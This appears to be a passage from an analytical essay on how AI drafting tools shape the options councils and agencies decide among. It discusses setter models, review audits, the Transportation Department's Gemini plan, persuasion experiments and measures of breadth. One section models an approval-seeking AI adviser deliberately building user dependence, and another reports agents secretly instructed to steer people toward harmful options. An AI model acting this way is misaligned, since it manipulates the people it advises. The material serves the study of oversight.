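A drafter can also gain by proposing nothing. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins studied this in the US Congress using each party's roll rate, the share of final-passage votes in which a bill passes although most of the party's members vote against it. They found that the majority party's roll rate in the House was very low, and much lower than the minority party's. They concluded that the majority's leaders use their control of the schedule to prevent floor votes on bills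 that would divide or defeat the party.

Keith Krehbiel objected in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007) that the minority party can be rolled more often than the majority party even when neither controls the agenda. Suppose the median legislator's ideal policy is at 50, the median majority party member's is at 60, and the median minority party member's is at 25. Existing policies are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an open floor moves each one to 50. Most of the majority party opposes this only when the existing policy is between 50 and 70, so it is rolled on 20% of votes. Most of the minority party opposes it when the existing policy is between 0 and 50, so it is rolled on 50%.

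If the majority's leaders controlled the schedule, they would block the bills on policies between 50 and 70, and the majority's roll rate would be zero instead of the 20% expected without control. But that 20% depends on where existing policies lie. If few are between 50 and 70, the majority will rarely be rolled even on an open floor. The blocked bills would show whether the leaders control the schedule, but they are missing from the record of votes.

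An investigator could similarly ask how often a council adopts measures that an AI drafter would have opposed. That requires knowing what the drafter opposes, which is harder to establish for a language model than for a party with a voting record.

### Formal and real authority

In the setter model, the council fully understands the proposal but cannot change it. In practice, the council often could change the proposal but does not know enough to do so. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) addresses this case by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

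In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent each try to learn about possible projects. If the principal learns enough, she picks her own favorite. If only the agent learns enough, he recommends his favorite and she approves it. She does so because a project she knows nothing about could be terrible, and their interests overlap enough that his choice is better than nothing. If the principal is informed 30% of the time and the agent 90%, he makes the effective decision in 63% of cases (0.7 × 0.9), although she has the right to make all of them.

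How much this harms the principal depends on how closely the principal's and agent's interests match. Aghion and Tirole also point out that a principal may benefit from checking less, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. That argument hardly applies to a chatbot, which does not put less work into the next draft because an official rejected the last one. Officials who use AI to draft therefore have one less reason to limit their checking.

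### What a person can still guarantee

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which Adam Oberman of McGill University and the Mila research institute published in August 2026, models how authority of this kind might slip away over time. It concerns an AI system that can only give advice. In each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes according to

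ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the latest message builds dependence and δ is how fast reliance fades.

The paper measures a person's power by the best result they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Its central result is that relying more on the adviser never raises this guarantee and may lower it, whatever the person's goals are. In the simplest example, a person values a hard task more than an easy one, and the adviser can always steer them to the easy one. At ε = 0.3, they can guarantee doing the hard task in only 70% of rounds.

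The adviser in the example wants approval, and people who rely on it approve more. A message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 now and adds 0.01 to reliance, which raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. The adviser discounts each round by 5%. In a session of 15 rounds, the discounted gain from a dependence-building message in the first round is 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds the gain is 0.102, so the message slightly increases total discounted approval. If the relationship has no end and reliance never fades, the adviser builds dependence for 64 rounds under the paper's formulas, until ε is about 0.47, and then stops.

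Oberman compares safeguards. Checking the system's influence at deployment gives no lasting protection, because the conversation later changes that influence. An enforced cap on reliance limits how far the guarantee can fall, and wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence. Neither undoes decisions that the advice has already steered.

The paper is about reliance, so applying it to agenda control takes a further step. In the roads example, a council can guarantee 50 if it can write its own budget, but only 20 if it can do no more than refuse the drafter's. The drafter's offer of 80 is worth no more to the council than 20. If officials lose the habit of writing alternatives, what they can guarantee falls from 50 to 20, even if every draft they receive in the meantime is excellent.

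Several assumptions limit how well the model fits drafting. It supposes that the adviser seeks approval, that reliance raises approval, and that the advice can recommend anything the person could have done, which is plausible for a chatbot. It also leaves out the possibility that a person uses the advice to form a different plan. Good officials do this with drafts, so the model probably overstates their loss. It could also understate losses, because it leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skill through disuse.

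### When the ratifier can ask for another draft

Rosenthal (1990) argues in *The Setter Model* that predicting an agenda's outcome requires specifying the setter's preferences. A language model may have no stable preference about roads budgets, but a bad fallback can still lead a council to accept the model's errors as readily as a deliberate skew. Suppose the model is asked four times and drafts budgets of 30, 45, 55 and 70. They average 50, the council's ideal, so they show no lean. With a reversion point of 20, the council accepts any of them, and the adopted budget is 12.5 points from its ideal on average. With a reversion point of 40, the council rejects the drafts of 30 and 70 and keeps 40, so the average distance falls to 7.5.

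If the four drafts were 64, 67, 70 and 73, the model would have a lean toward larger budgets, and the council would end up well above 50 even without any motive for a large budget in the system. The gain might go to a contractor or to nobody. For AI drafters, the distance between the outcome and what the council would pick under open choice is therefore a more useful measure than any that depends on motive. Investigators can estimate the lean by repeating the request.

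The most important difference between a chatbot and the Oregon superintendents is that an official can usually tell the chatbot to try again. If the official knows that the town wants about 50, asks for that and gets it, the official is making the proposal, so the drafter's advantage disappears and the setter model no longer applies.

The drafter regains its advantage when waiting for another draft hurts the council. Suppose the council expects the next draft to be 50, but waiting for it is as bad for the council as 5 points of unwanted spending. It will then accept anything up to 55 now. If the delay is as bad as 12 points, it will accept up to 62. If the delay is as bad as 30 points or more, as it may be on the last night before a budget lapses, the council will again accept up to 80. Drafting tools make writing faster, but they do not postpone the meeting or give councilors more time to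 read.

The advantage also returns when the ratifier doesn't know what to ask for. A council that has never heard of a cheaper option cannot request it. A mistake about the reversion point does more damage. If that point is actually 40, the council should refuse anything above 60. But if the draft convinces councilors that spending will fall to 10 without the new budget, they will accept up to 90. The Oregon voters who overlooked state aid made the same kind of mistake. It is therefore worth checking what the draft says will happen if the council does nothing before checking its recommendation.

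Lupia (1992) studied voters who know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what the proposal's sponsor wants. They can still vote reasonably well if they have a credible endorsement, or if putting a proposal on the ballot is expensive, since a sponsor will pay only for a change worth more than the cost. Endorsements from people who know the subject still help when AI drafts proposals, but cost becomes a weaker clue, because a proposal that takes five minutes to write reveals little about how much anyone wants it.

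Councilors may also approve some drafts without considering them, and the next section covers how often people do this. If the council in the roads example did so, a drafter who wanted 100 could ask for 100 and hope that nobody looked. With a reversion point of 20, this would bring the drafter more on average than the safe offer of 80 only if the council approved more than three quarters of its drafts without considering them.

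The person who can ask for another draft is often not the person who votes. Kingsland's city manager could have asked ChatGPT for any number of versions of the data center ordinance, while the council voted on one. The council had the right to amend the text, but doing so during a meeting requires someone who already knows what the amendment should be.

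## Human approval: what acceptance rates and framing experiments reveal

The approval rate is the simplest thing to count about a ratifier, but a high rate is consistent with several explanations. Suppose a town's lawyers approve 98% of the ordinances that a chatbot drafts for them. The drafts may be good, or the lawyers may not be reading them. The chatbot, or whoever writes its instructions, may have learned what the lawyers refuse and stopped offering it. Under the setter model, the lawyers may also read a draft carefully and dislike it, but approve it because the fallback is worse.

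### Planting defects

An investigator can test whether a high approval rate reflects good drafts or careless review by adding drafts with known defects to the queue. Suppose Office A and Office B each approve 980 of 1,000 ordinary drafts. Each also receives 50 test drafts with a defect, such as a fine ten times the legal limit. Office A stops 40 of the 50, and Office B stops 5.

Those catch rates can be used to estimate how many defective drafts each office reviewed. If Office A catches 80% of defects, its 20 ordinary rejections imply about 25 defective drafts (20 / 0.8). If Office B catches 10%, its 20 ordinary rejections imply about 200 (20 / 0.1).

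| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drafts approved | 980 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |
| Planted defects caught | 80% | 10% |
| Implied defective drafts | 25 | 200 |
| Implied defective drafts approved | 5 | 180 |

The calculation assumes that the offices rejected only defective drafts and that planted defects are as hard to spot as real ones. If half of each office's rejections were mistakes, both estimates would halve. With only fifty tests, Office B's true catch rate could be from about 4% to 21%, which means it would have had between roughly 90 and 470 defective drafts.

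Airports test security staff this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The method's main weakness is that frequent tests make people more alert than usual. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the example, the tests raise the share of defective drafts in Office A's queue from 2.5% to about 7%, so its staff may be less careful in an ordinary year than the 80% suggests.

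A trial with doctors came close to a planted-defect test. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with a chatbot's advice, which they were free to ignore. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive either sound advice throughout or advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those given sound advice scored about 85% and those given errors about 73%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment, although all the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training. The sample is small, but the participants were professionals working in their own field.

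For agenda control, the kind of defect matters as much as the catch rate, because a lawyer who spots a wrong fine may never notice that a traffic report omits a bus lane. To test whether reviewers notice defects in the options, an investigator could delete an option that the town's engineers had already costed, or misstate what will happen if the council does nothing, the mistake that helped Oregon's school boards. An office might catch 80% of the wrong fines but 10% of the missing options, and only the second figure is relevant to nondecisions.

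Planting defects in drafts doesn't reveal whether the model proposes only what reviewers will approve. Office A's careful lawyers would approve just as many drafts if the model had left out every measure they dislike.

### Time, edits and requests for other options

Other measures come from ordinary records and need no tests. Review time is the easiest to collect. A 12,000-word rule takes about 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an official who approved it after six minutes did not read it all, though an expert may need to read only a few clauses. A long review proves less, because the official may have left the file open while doing something else or spent the time fixing a bad draft.

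The amount edited is also ambiguous. Rewriting 600 of those 12,000 words for style changes 5% of the text without changing the policy. Changing one "may" to "shall" turns a discretion into a duty but would barely change the edit count. As with the approval rate, a low edit count is also consistent with both a good draft and an unread one.

Requests for other options come closest of the three to measuring agenda control, because they show a ratifier looking beyond the option set. But a report that already contains six sensible measures will prompt fewer requests than one that contains two. If officials put their requests to the same chatbot, the new draft will miss the same things it missed before. An office that must always ask for three options may get one real proposal and two dummies. Records of requests are also hard to obtain, since few governments keep or release chat logs as full as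 Kingsland's.

### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft federal regulations. At a demonstration in December, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing rules, according to one person who attended. At a later meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

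One employee took the presentation to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". Proofreading produces the records that are hardest to interpret, with high approval, short reviews and small edits. The demonstration also included an obvious defect that a reviewer could easily catch. Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but, as one attendee recalled, it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

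Faster drafting also leaves less time to review each rule. Suppose ten lawyers have 16,000 working hours a year between them. They could spend 800 hours on each of 20 rules, but only 80 on each of 200. By then, the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

The department did not respond to ProPublica. Its later AI policy, dated August 26, requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results that the department uses for a final action document, a term that presumably covers regulations (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The policy sets no minimum effort for this review, so an employee who corrects only the punctuation could claim to have met the requirement. The posted copy carries Secretary Sean Duffy's name and gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026". Unless that copy is a working version,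 someone approved it with the placeholder still in it.

Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that an agency cannot meet its legal duties by rubber-stamping or merely proofreading a model's output, though he calls the argument untested. Agencies must weigh the relevant factors, explain their reasoning and answer public comments. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency "entirely" failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. US administrative law therefore already has a test for some omissions, and judges decide what belongs in the reference set.

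Ascher also notes that a claim of rubber-stamping depends on evidence of how officials reviewed a rule, not on what the rule contains. Records of the time they spent and the edits they made therefore have practical as well as academic value.

ProPublica's source said that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. In July, Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported fears that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). These predictions don't show how carefully the department's staff read what Gemini writes.

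### Reviewers who push back

Reviewers do object in the US House of Representatives' Office of the Legislative Counsel, which turns members' ideas into legal text. One person who had advised the office told Politico that it spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would take to draft it from scratch (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*).

That is one anonymous estimate, but the office's lawyers have specific complaints. The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian account of the same reporting, describes several. A bill that defines "state" as one of the 50 states excludes the District of Columbia and Indian reservations from a federal program. AI drafts often cite the wrong sections of the US Code. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI would miss nuances such as the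 choice between a tax deduction, a tax credit, an exemption and a direct grant.

Ballou's example is the most relevant to agenda control because it involves four different policies. A lawyer who receives a vague request for tax relief can ask the member which one they want. If the chatbot has already drafted the request as a deduction, the bill may arrive without the other three options, and a reviewer who checks only the citations will pass it.

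The office's workload figures are firmer than its figures on AI. Warren Burke, the legislative counsel, testified in March that the office had prepared 30,494 bills in the previous two-year Congress, although members introduced only 10,564. The Insider reports that the office had 61 attorneys in that period, which works out to about 500 bills each, or one per working day, not counting 21,484 amendments. The office has since grown to 78 attorneys, but 58% have less than ten years' service.

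Requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress were up 72% from two years earlier. Gizmodo dates that figure to a 2025 statement by Burke. It covers requests of every kind, so it doesn't measure AI drafting. Burke's warning was also broader than the headlines. He said text from outside authors takes much longer to check, whether a person or a computer wrote it. Nobody has published a comparison of review times for AI drafts and lobbyists' drafts, which would show how much of the burden is new.

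The office can fix bills but cannot block them. According to The Insider, delays might lead members to introduce AI-generated bills without sending them to the office's lawyers. Recorded complaints would then fall because fewer people were checking. Nobody has yet identified an entirely AI-written bill that went to a vote in either chamber.

Reviewers at the Congressional Research Service, which writes analysis for Congress, found that fewer than 3% of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries met the service's accuracy standards, according to Legis1. We can infer little from this about how good a better system's summaries could have been, but the reviewers were clearly not approving drafts automatically.

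Other uses in Congress have no such reviewer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the lawmakers' questions. A witness list is a kind of option set because it determines whose views the members will hear, and leaving a witness off creates no error in the list for anyone to correct.

### How wording and suggestions change choices

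A draft can steer its readers even if it contains no errors. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss purchases and personal conflicts with an AI agent and rate the available options before and after. Some agents were neutral, and others had hidden instructions to promote a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, about 62% of people moved toward harmful options after talking to the manipulative agent, compared with about 36% for the neutral one. In the personal scenarios, the figures were about 42% and 13%. A third agent, given a set of psychological tactics, was no more effective than the one given only a goal.

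Fisher, Feng and colleagues came closer to a council's work in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as mayors and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants discussed their budgets with a chatbot and could then revise them. Chatbots with a liberal or conservative slant moved budgets toward that slant, even among people from the other party. Knowing more about AI was only weakly associated with a smaller shift. Because the researchers had fixed the four spending areas, the experiment measured the effect of framing within an option set. It did not test whether participants would notice a missing area, such as roads.

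Disclosure, which Ascher recommends for AI-drafted rules, may do little to reduce such effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. The message moved their support for the policy by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale on average, and the shift was about the same whether it was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. Disclosure would still help a court or an auditor find the rules worth examining.

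AI suggestions can also change people's attitudes while they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about public questions while an assistant offered slanted autocompletions. The writers' attitudes moved toward the assistant's side, more than when people only read similar suggestions. Most did not notice the slant, and warning them before or after did not undo the shift. This work built on a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society and an opinionated assistant changed both their posts and their later survey answers.

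In earlier work on ordering effects, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported that biased search rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

People do resist AI advice, sometimes too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave AI predictions to 180 radiologists, whose diagnoses did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced overreliance on AI among 199 people with interfaces that made them think first, for example by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which may be why drafting tools rarely include them.

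Most of these participants were unfamiliar with the subject, worked online and had nothing at stake. A roads engineer with twenty years in the same town should be harder to sway. Kingsland's councilors, voting on data center rules, were probably more like the online participants.

### The illusion of opting

All these experiments test how people choose among options that somebody else has set. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the more serious influence comes earlier. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting. People opt when they take a consequential and often irreversible step as their own, aware of the alternatives it closes off. They convert when they come under a new outlook through coercion, and they drift when they end up somewhere through inertia. A person can select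 an option in any of the three cases, so selecting one is not enough to count as opting.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Before anyone selects an option, somebody or something has defined what the decision is about. An AI system can do this by turning need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score.
2. That definition makes some futures look realistic and lets others drop out of view.
3. The person then selects without coercion, so the choice looks free.
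4. But the person has had less chance to form, question and revise the aims behind the choice, so it may be drift that looks like opting.

A fair example is Ji's student, who picks computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also reorganizing the entry-level jobs. Nobody deceived the student, and many other degrees were available.

Ji accepts the objection that teachers, parents and planning officers also shape what people think possible, but claims that AI differs by compressing many loose influences into a single quick path that seems complete. Ji offers no experiment to support this empirical claim. The argument as it stands is also hard to refute, a complaint Merelman made about false consensus. The illusion can arise among many options and without any feeling of pressure, so neither counting the options nor interviewing people could show that it was absent.

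An experiment could test whether a model's report changes how planning officers understand a decision. Suppose 200 officers receive a file on a congested main street. Half write down their aims and possible measures before reading the report, and half read the report first. All of them then say what the decision is mainly about. If 60 of the 100 who wrote first name reducing car trips, but only 30 of the 100 who read first do, the report has changed what officers think they are deciding. Counts of 45 and 43 would suggest that it hasn't. A third group that never sees the report would show whether writing a list first has an effect of its own.

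The evidence is mixed. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions on bail and government loans. In the loans task, a risk score made people more averse to risk and cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. The score only predicted risk, but people gave risk more weight relative to everything else, which is close to Ji's first two steps. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) found that people predicting re-arrests did not anchor on an algorithm's prediction. Ji cites both studies as evidence that algorithms reshape judgment. The second study doesn't support that claim well, but it doesn't refute it either, because its participants had a fixed question to answer and no aims to form.

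AI can also widen what a legislator considers. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, used AI tools to see how other states protect the data they hold. The search led her to the State Information Practices Act, then to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and finally to a bill based on California's law. She told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that she also runs her proposals past another person. In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo worries that models trained on existing laws will pull new ones toward past practice. Priestley's bill gave Vermont a new option, but it also fits Calo's concern because that option was already law in California.

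Ji writes mainly about choices that shape a person's life. The argument applies less to an ordinance, which a council can usually repeal, than to a bypass, which is permanent. It also applies more strongly to residents, who live with the road but never saw the report. Ji recommends keeping a durable record of the assumptions behind a recommendation, so that people can return to the alternatives if the chosen path fails. Under its policy, the Transportation Department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have moved them into a records system. On Zerzan's 30-day timetable, the first request to Gemini could be deleted more than three weeks before the draft rule left the department.

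## Breadth: how wide a range of options is offered

The breadth of an option set is how much its options differ from one another. A traffic report that lists three different measures offers a council more choice than one that lists five versions of the same measure.

Economists have studied a similar question as freedom of choice. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher after her society has ruled out most occupations as unsuitable for women, including civil engineering, which she preferred. Foster calls this "agenda manipulation" and asks how to measure the freedom a list of options gives the person choosing.

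### Why counting options is not enough

The best-known answer comes from the economists Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They proposed three axioms for comparing lists:

1. Any two lists with a single option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
2. A list of two options offers more freedom than a list with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two lists, or removing an option that both contain, does not change how they rank.

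Each axiom sounds reasonable, but the only ranking that satisfies all three is a count of the options. Suppose one list contains only a parking charge of $2.10 an hour and another contains only a bus lane. They offer equal freedom under the first axiom. Adding a parking charge of $2.00 an hour to both lists keeps them equal under the third. A choice between $2.00 and $2.10 therefore offers as much freedom as a choice between a parking charge and a bus lane.

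Foster traced this result mainly to the first axiom. He weakened the second to require only that an extra option never reduces freedom, and the third to cover adding options but not removing them. The only rankings left were those that count options up to some cap and ignore the rest. A cap makes sense if a council can't weigh more than four measures in an evening, but near-copies still count toward the four. Foster thinks counting is about the best anyone can do without information about the options, though an auditor with a council's report has that information.

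### Measures that take similarity into account

One approach is to compare lists by the range of their options as well as the number, as Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) did in *Freedom of choice*.

Another approach starts from the distance between each pair of options, as Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, did for species. In the simplest version, the list is built one option at a time, and each new option adds to the total its distance from the nearest option already there. A near-copy then adds almost nothing. But the total can depend on the order. Suppose three measures score 0, 5 and 10 on a cost scale. Adding them in that order gives 5 + 5 = 10, but adding the 10 before the 5 gives 10 + 5 = 15. The order stops mattering only if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. Distances on an evolutionary tree have this property, but distances between traffic measures generally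 don't. Weitzman also devised a more general formula, under which an option can add more to a longer list than to a shorter one. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, consider this counterintuitive.

Their own approach, in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), uses attributes instead of distances. Each attribute has a weight, and the value of a list is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. Suppose four attributes each have a weight of 1: raising revenue, reducing car trips, helping bus passengers and adding road space. A parking charge has the first two, so a list of five parking charges is worth 2. Adding a bus lane raises the value to 3 because it helps bus passengers. The bus lane also reduces car trips, but the list already has that attribute. Adding a bypass, which adds road space, raises the value to 4.

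The difficulty is that someone has to choose the attributes and their weights. Any group of options might share something that the others lack, so the eight measures for the jammed main street could have up to 255 different attributes, one for each possible group.

### Three measures on one example

For auditing a draft, three simpler measures are easier to calculate and explain:

- **The effective number of distinct options.** This is the effective number of topics, exp(H), with kinds of option in place of topics.
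- **The mean pairwise distance.** The auditor scores each option on the same scales, calculates the distance between every two options, and takes the average.
- **The span.** For each dimension that the ratifier cares about, the auditor subtracts the lowest score on the list from the highest.

Suppose the council cares about cost and reducing car trips, and an engineer scores each measure from 0 to 10 on both. The distance between two measures is the difference in their cost scores plus the difference in their trip scores. Parking charges of $2.00, $2.10, $2.20, $2.30 and $2.40 all score 1 for cost, and their trip scores run from 3.0 to 3.4 in steps of 0.1. A bus lane scores 4 for cost and 5 for trips. A bypass scores 10 for cost and 0 for trips.

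| List | Options | Effective number | Mean distance | Span, cost | Span, trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parking charges | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $2.00 parking charge, bus lane, bypass | 3 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 9 | 5 |
| All five charges, bus lane, bypass | 7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 9 | 5 |

The three real alternatives score higher than the five near-copies on every measure except the count. The effective number of options depends on how the auditor groups them, as it did for topics. The five parking charges are easy to treat as one kind at these prices, but this would be harder if they ran from $2 to $10 in small steps, because a $2 charge and a $10 charge are different policies.

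The result also depends on the formula. Nehring and Puppe describe a family of indices that differ in how much weight they give to the most common kinds. The seven-option list scores 3 if the auditor only counts the kinds, 2.2 with entropy, 1.8 with the inverse of the sum of squared shares, and 1.4 if only the largest share matters. Nehring and Puppe point out that nobody has offered a good reason to prefer one index in the family over another.

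### Padding, decoys and the wrong dimension

The seven-option list is the three-option list with padding. A council can do everything with it that it could with the shorter list, yet the effective number falls by about a quarter and the mean distance by half. Nehring and Puppe explain such conflicts by distinguishing absolute diversity, which is the richness of what a collection contains, from relative diversity, which is how mixed the collection is. Adding copies can reduce relative diversity but never absolute diversity.

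Whether the span or the effective number suits a council better depends on how much of the list the councilors read. If they read all of it, the repeated options waste their time, but they still see every alternative. If they stop after the fourth option and the parking charges come first, they never see the bus lane. Reporting both numbers shows when a list contains real alternatives among many copies.

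Near-copies also distort the mean distance. If two options are 10 apart, the mean is 10. Adding a near-copy of one reduces it to about 6.7. If the near-copy becomes identical to the original, the list has only two distinct options and the mean jumps back to 10. Nehring and Puppe reject averages for this reason. An auditor can reduce the problem by merging near-copies before calculating the mean.

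Decoys are harder to handle. Suppose the officer adds a ban on all cars in the town to the five parking charges, expecting nobody to vote for it. If the ban scores 2 for cost and 10 for reducing trips, the span on trips rises from 0.4 to 7 and the mean distance from 0.2 to 2.7, but in practice the council still has only parking charges to choose from. A decoy may also change how people choose among the other options. Experiments on consumer choice have found that adding an option plainly worse than another can draw people toward the better one.

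One of the rankings that Foster discusses handles decoys well. It allows for several preferences the chooser might have. One list offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under each of those preferences. If these are the preferences of a council's seven members, the ban adds nothing because it is nobody's favorite. The bus lane adds something if even one member prefers it to every parking charge.

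But this test can also rule out options that belong on the list. The officer in the earlier example left out the road charge because the shopkeepers on the council would vote it down. Judged by their preferences, the road charge adds nothing, just like the ban. The test needs the preferences of residents as well as councilors to tell a decoy from an unwelcome alternative.

A list can also be broad on dimensions that don't matter. Nehring and Puppe have a geometric example of two sets with identical pairwise distances but different coverage, which is easy to turn into traffic measures:

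| Measure | Needs construction | Limits driving in the center | Drivers pay | Needs another body's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retime the traffic signals | no | no | no | no |
| Raise charges at the railway's car park | no | no | yes | yes |
| Build a pay car park | yes | no | yes | no |
| Charge for driving into the center | no | yes | yes | no |
| Widen a junction on the state highway | yes | no | no | yes |

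One report offers the first three measures and the road charge. Another offers the first three and the junction. In both reports, any two measures differ on exactly two of the four features, so the mean distance is 2. But the second report contains nothing that limits driving in the center. The span would show this only if the auditor had included that feature, and an auditor who scored the reports on cost alone would miss it. Breadth therefore describes the variety among the listed options, and identifying which reasonable options are missing requires the methods of the next section.

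### How alike AI outputs are

Breadth matters across drafts as well as within each one if one model drafts for many councils, or if several models tend to produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies of how similar models' answers are. It used 100 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot, such as requests for a slogan or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. To measure similarity, it converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. Two texts with closely matching meanings have a similarity near 1.

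The average similarity among a single model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore not produce real variety. A council that consults a second chatbot may get much the same answer.

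Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures lack a proper comparison. The reference point was the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, about 0.11, which any two sensible answers to the same question will exceed. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Among all of Jiang and colleagues' same-question pairs, about 61% exceeded 0.8. That is two to three times the share among pairs expressing different ideas, a much smaller gap than the original comparison suggests. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

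The least similar models in the original study had a similarity of 0.71, about the same as two different ideas on one question. The models' ideas may still be the same, because the similarity figure can't reliably distinguish matching ideas from different ones.

Counting ideas is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the effective number of comparisons was still 6.2 because 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9. Of the 37 comparisons found, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors.

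When drafting, an official who repeatedly asks a model for one recommendation may therefore see far less of its range than one who asks for a list. The choice of model also matters, because 5 of the 15 models gave most of the answers that offered several metaphors.

Comparing time to a river may not be a fault of AI either, since people have done it since Heraclitus. To find out whether models give a narrower range of answers than people, researchers need human answers to the same questions, and neither study has them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

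Prompting can help widen the range of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings across 12 topics, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling images, or asking it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers the labeler could classify fell from 48% to about 34%, and one measure of the embeddings' spread more than tripled. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the proportion of answers the labeler could not classify roughly doubled.

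The gap between the last two measures matters to auditors because new phrasing can make texts differ more without adding ideas. A tool that compares the wording of two traffic reports might rate them as very different even when both recommend a parking charge. An auditor should extract the policies from each report and compare those.

Studies disagree on whether using AI narrows the range of ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of very short stories ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative on average, but the stories were more alike. In a larger experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found that heavy exposure to AI ideas made a group's ideas more diverse, although the individual ideas were no more creative. Meincke and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's ideas for new products varied less than those of groups of people, but that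 better prompts closed most of the gap. These creative tasks had no budget or law to limit the answers. In a council report, such limits would probably make both people's and models' proposals more alike.

### The range a system can be brought to recommend

A report can list many options even if the model that wrote it always recommends the same one. Suppose a chatbot includes a parking charge, a bus lane and a road charge in every report, but recommends the parking charge even after officials explain that the council has promised to cut traffic by a third. A council that follows the recommendations will choose the parking charge every time.

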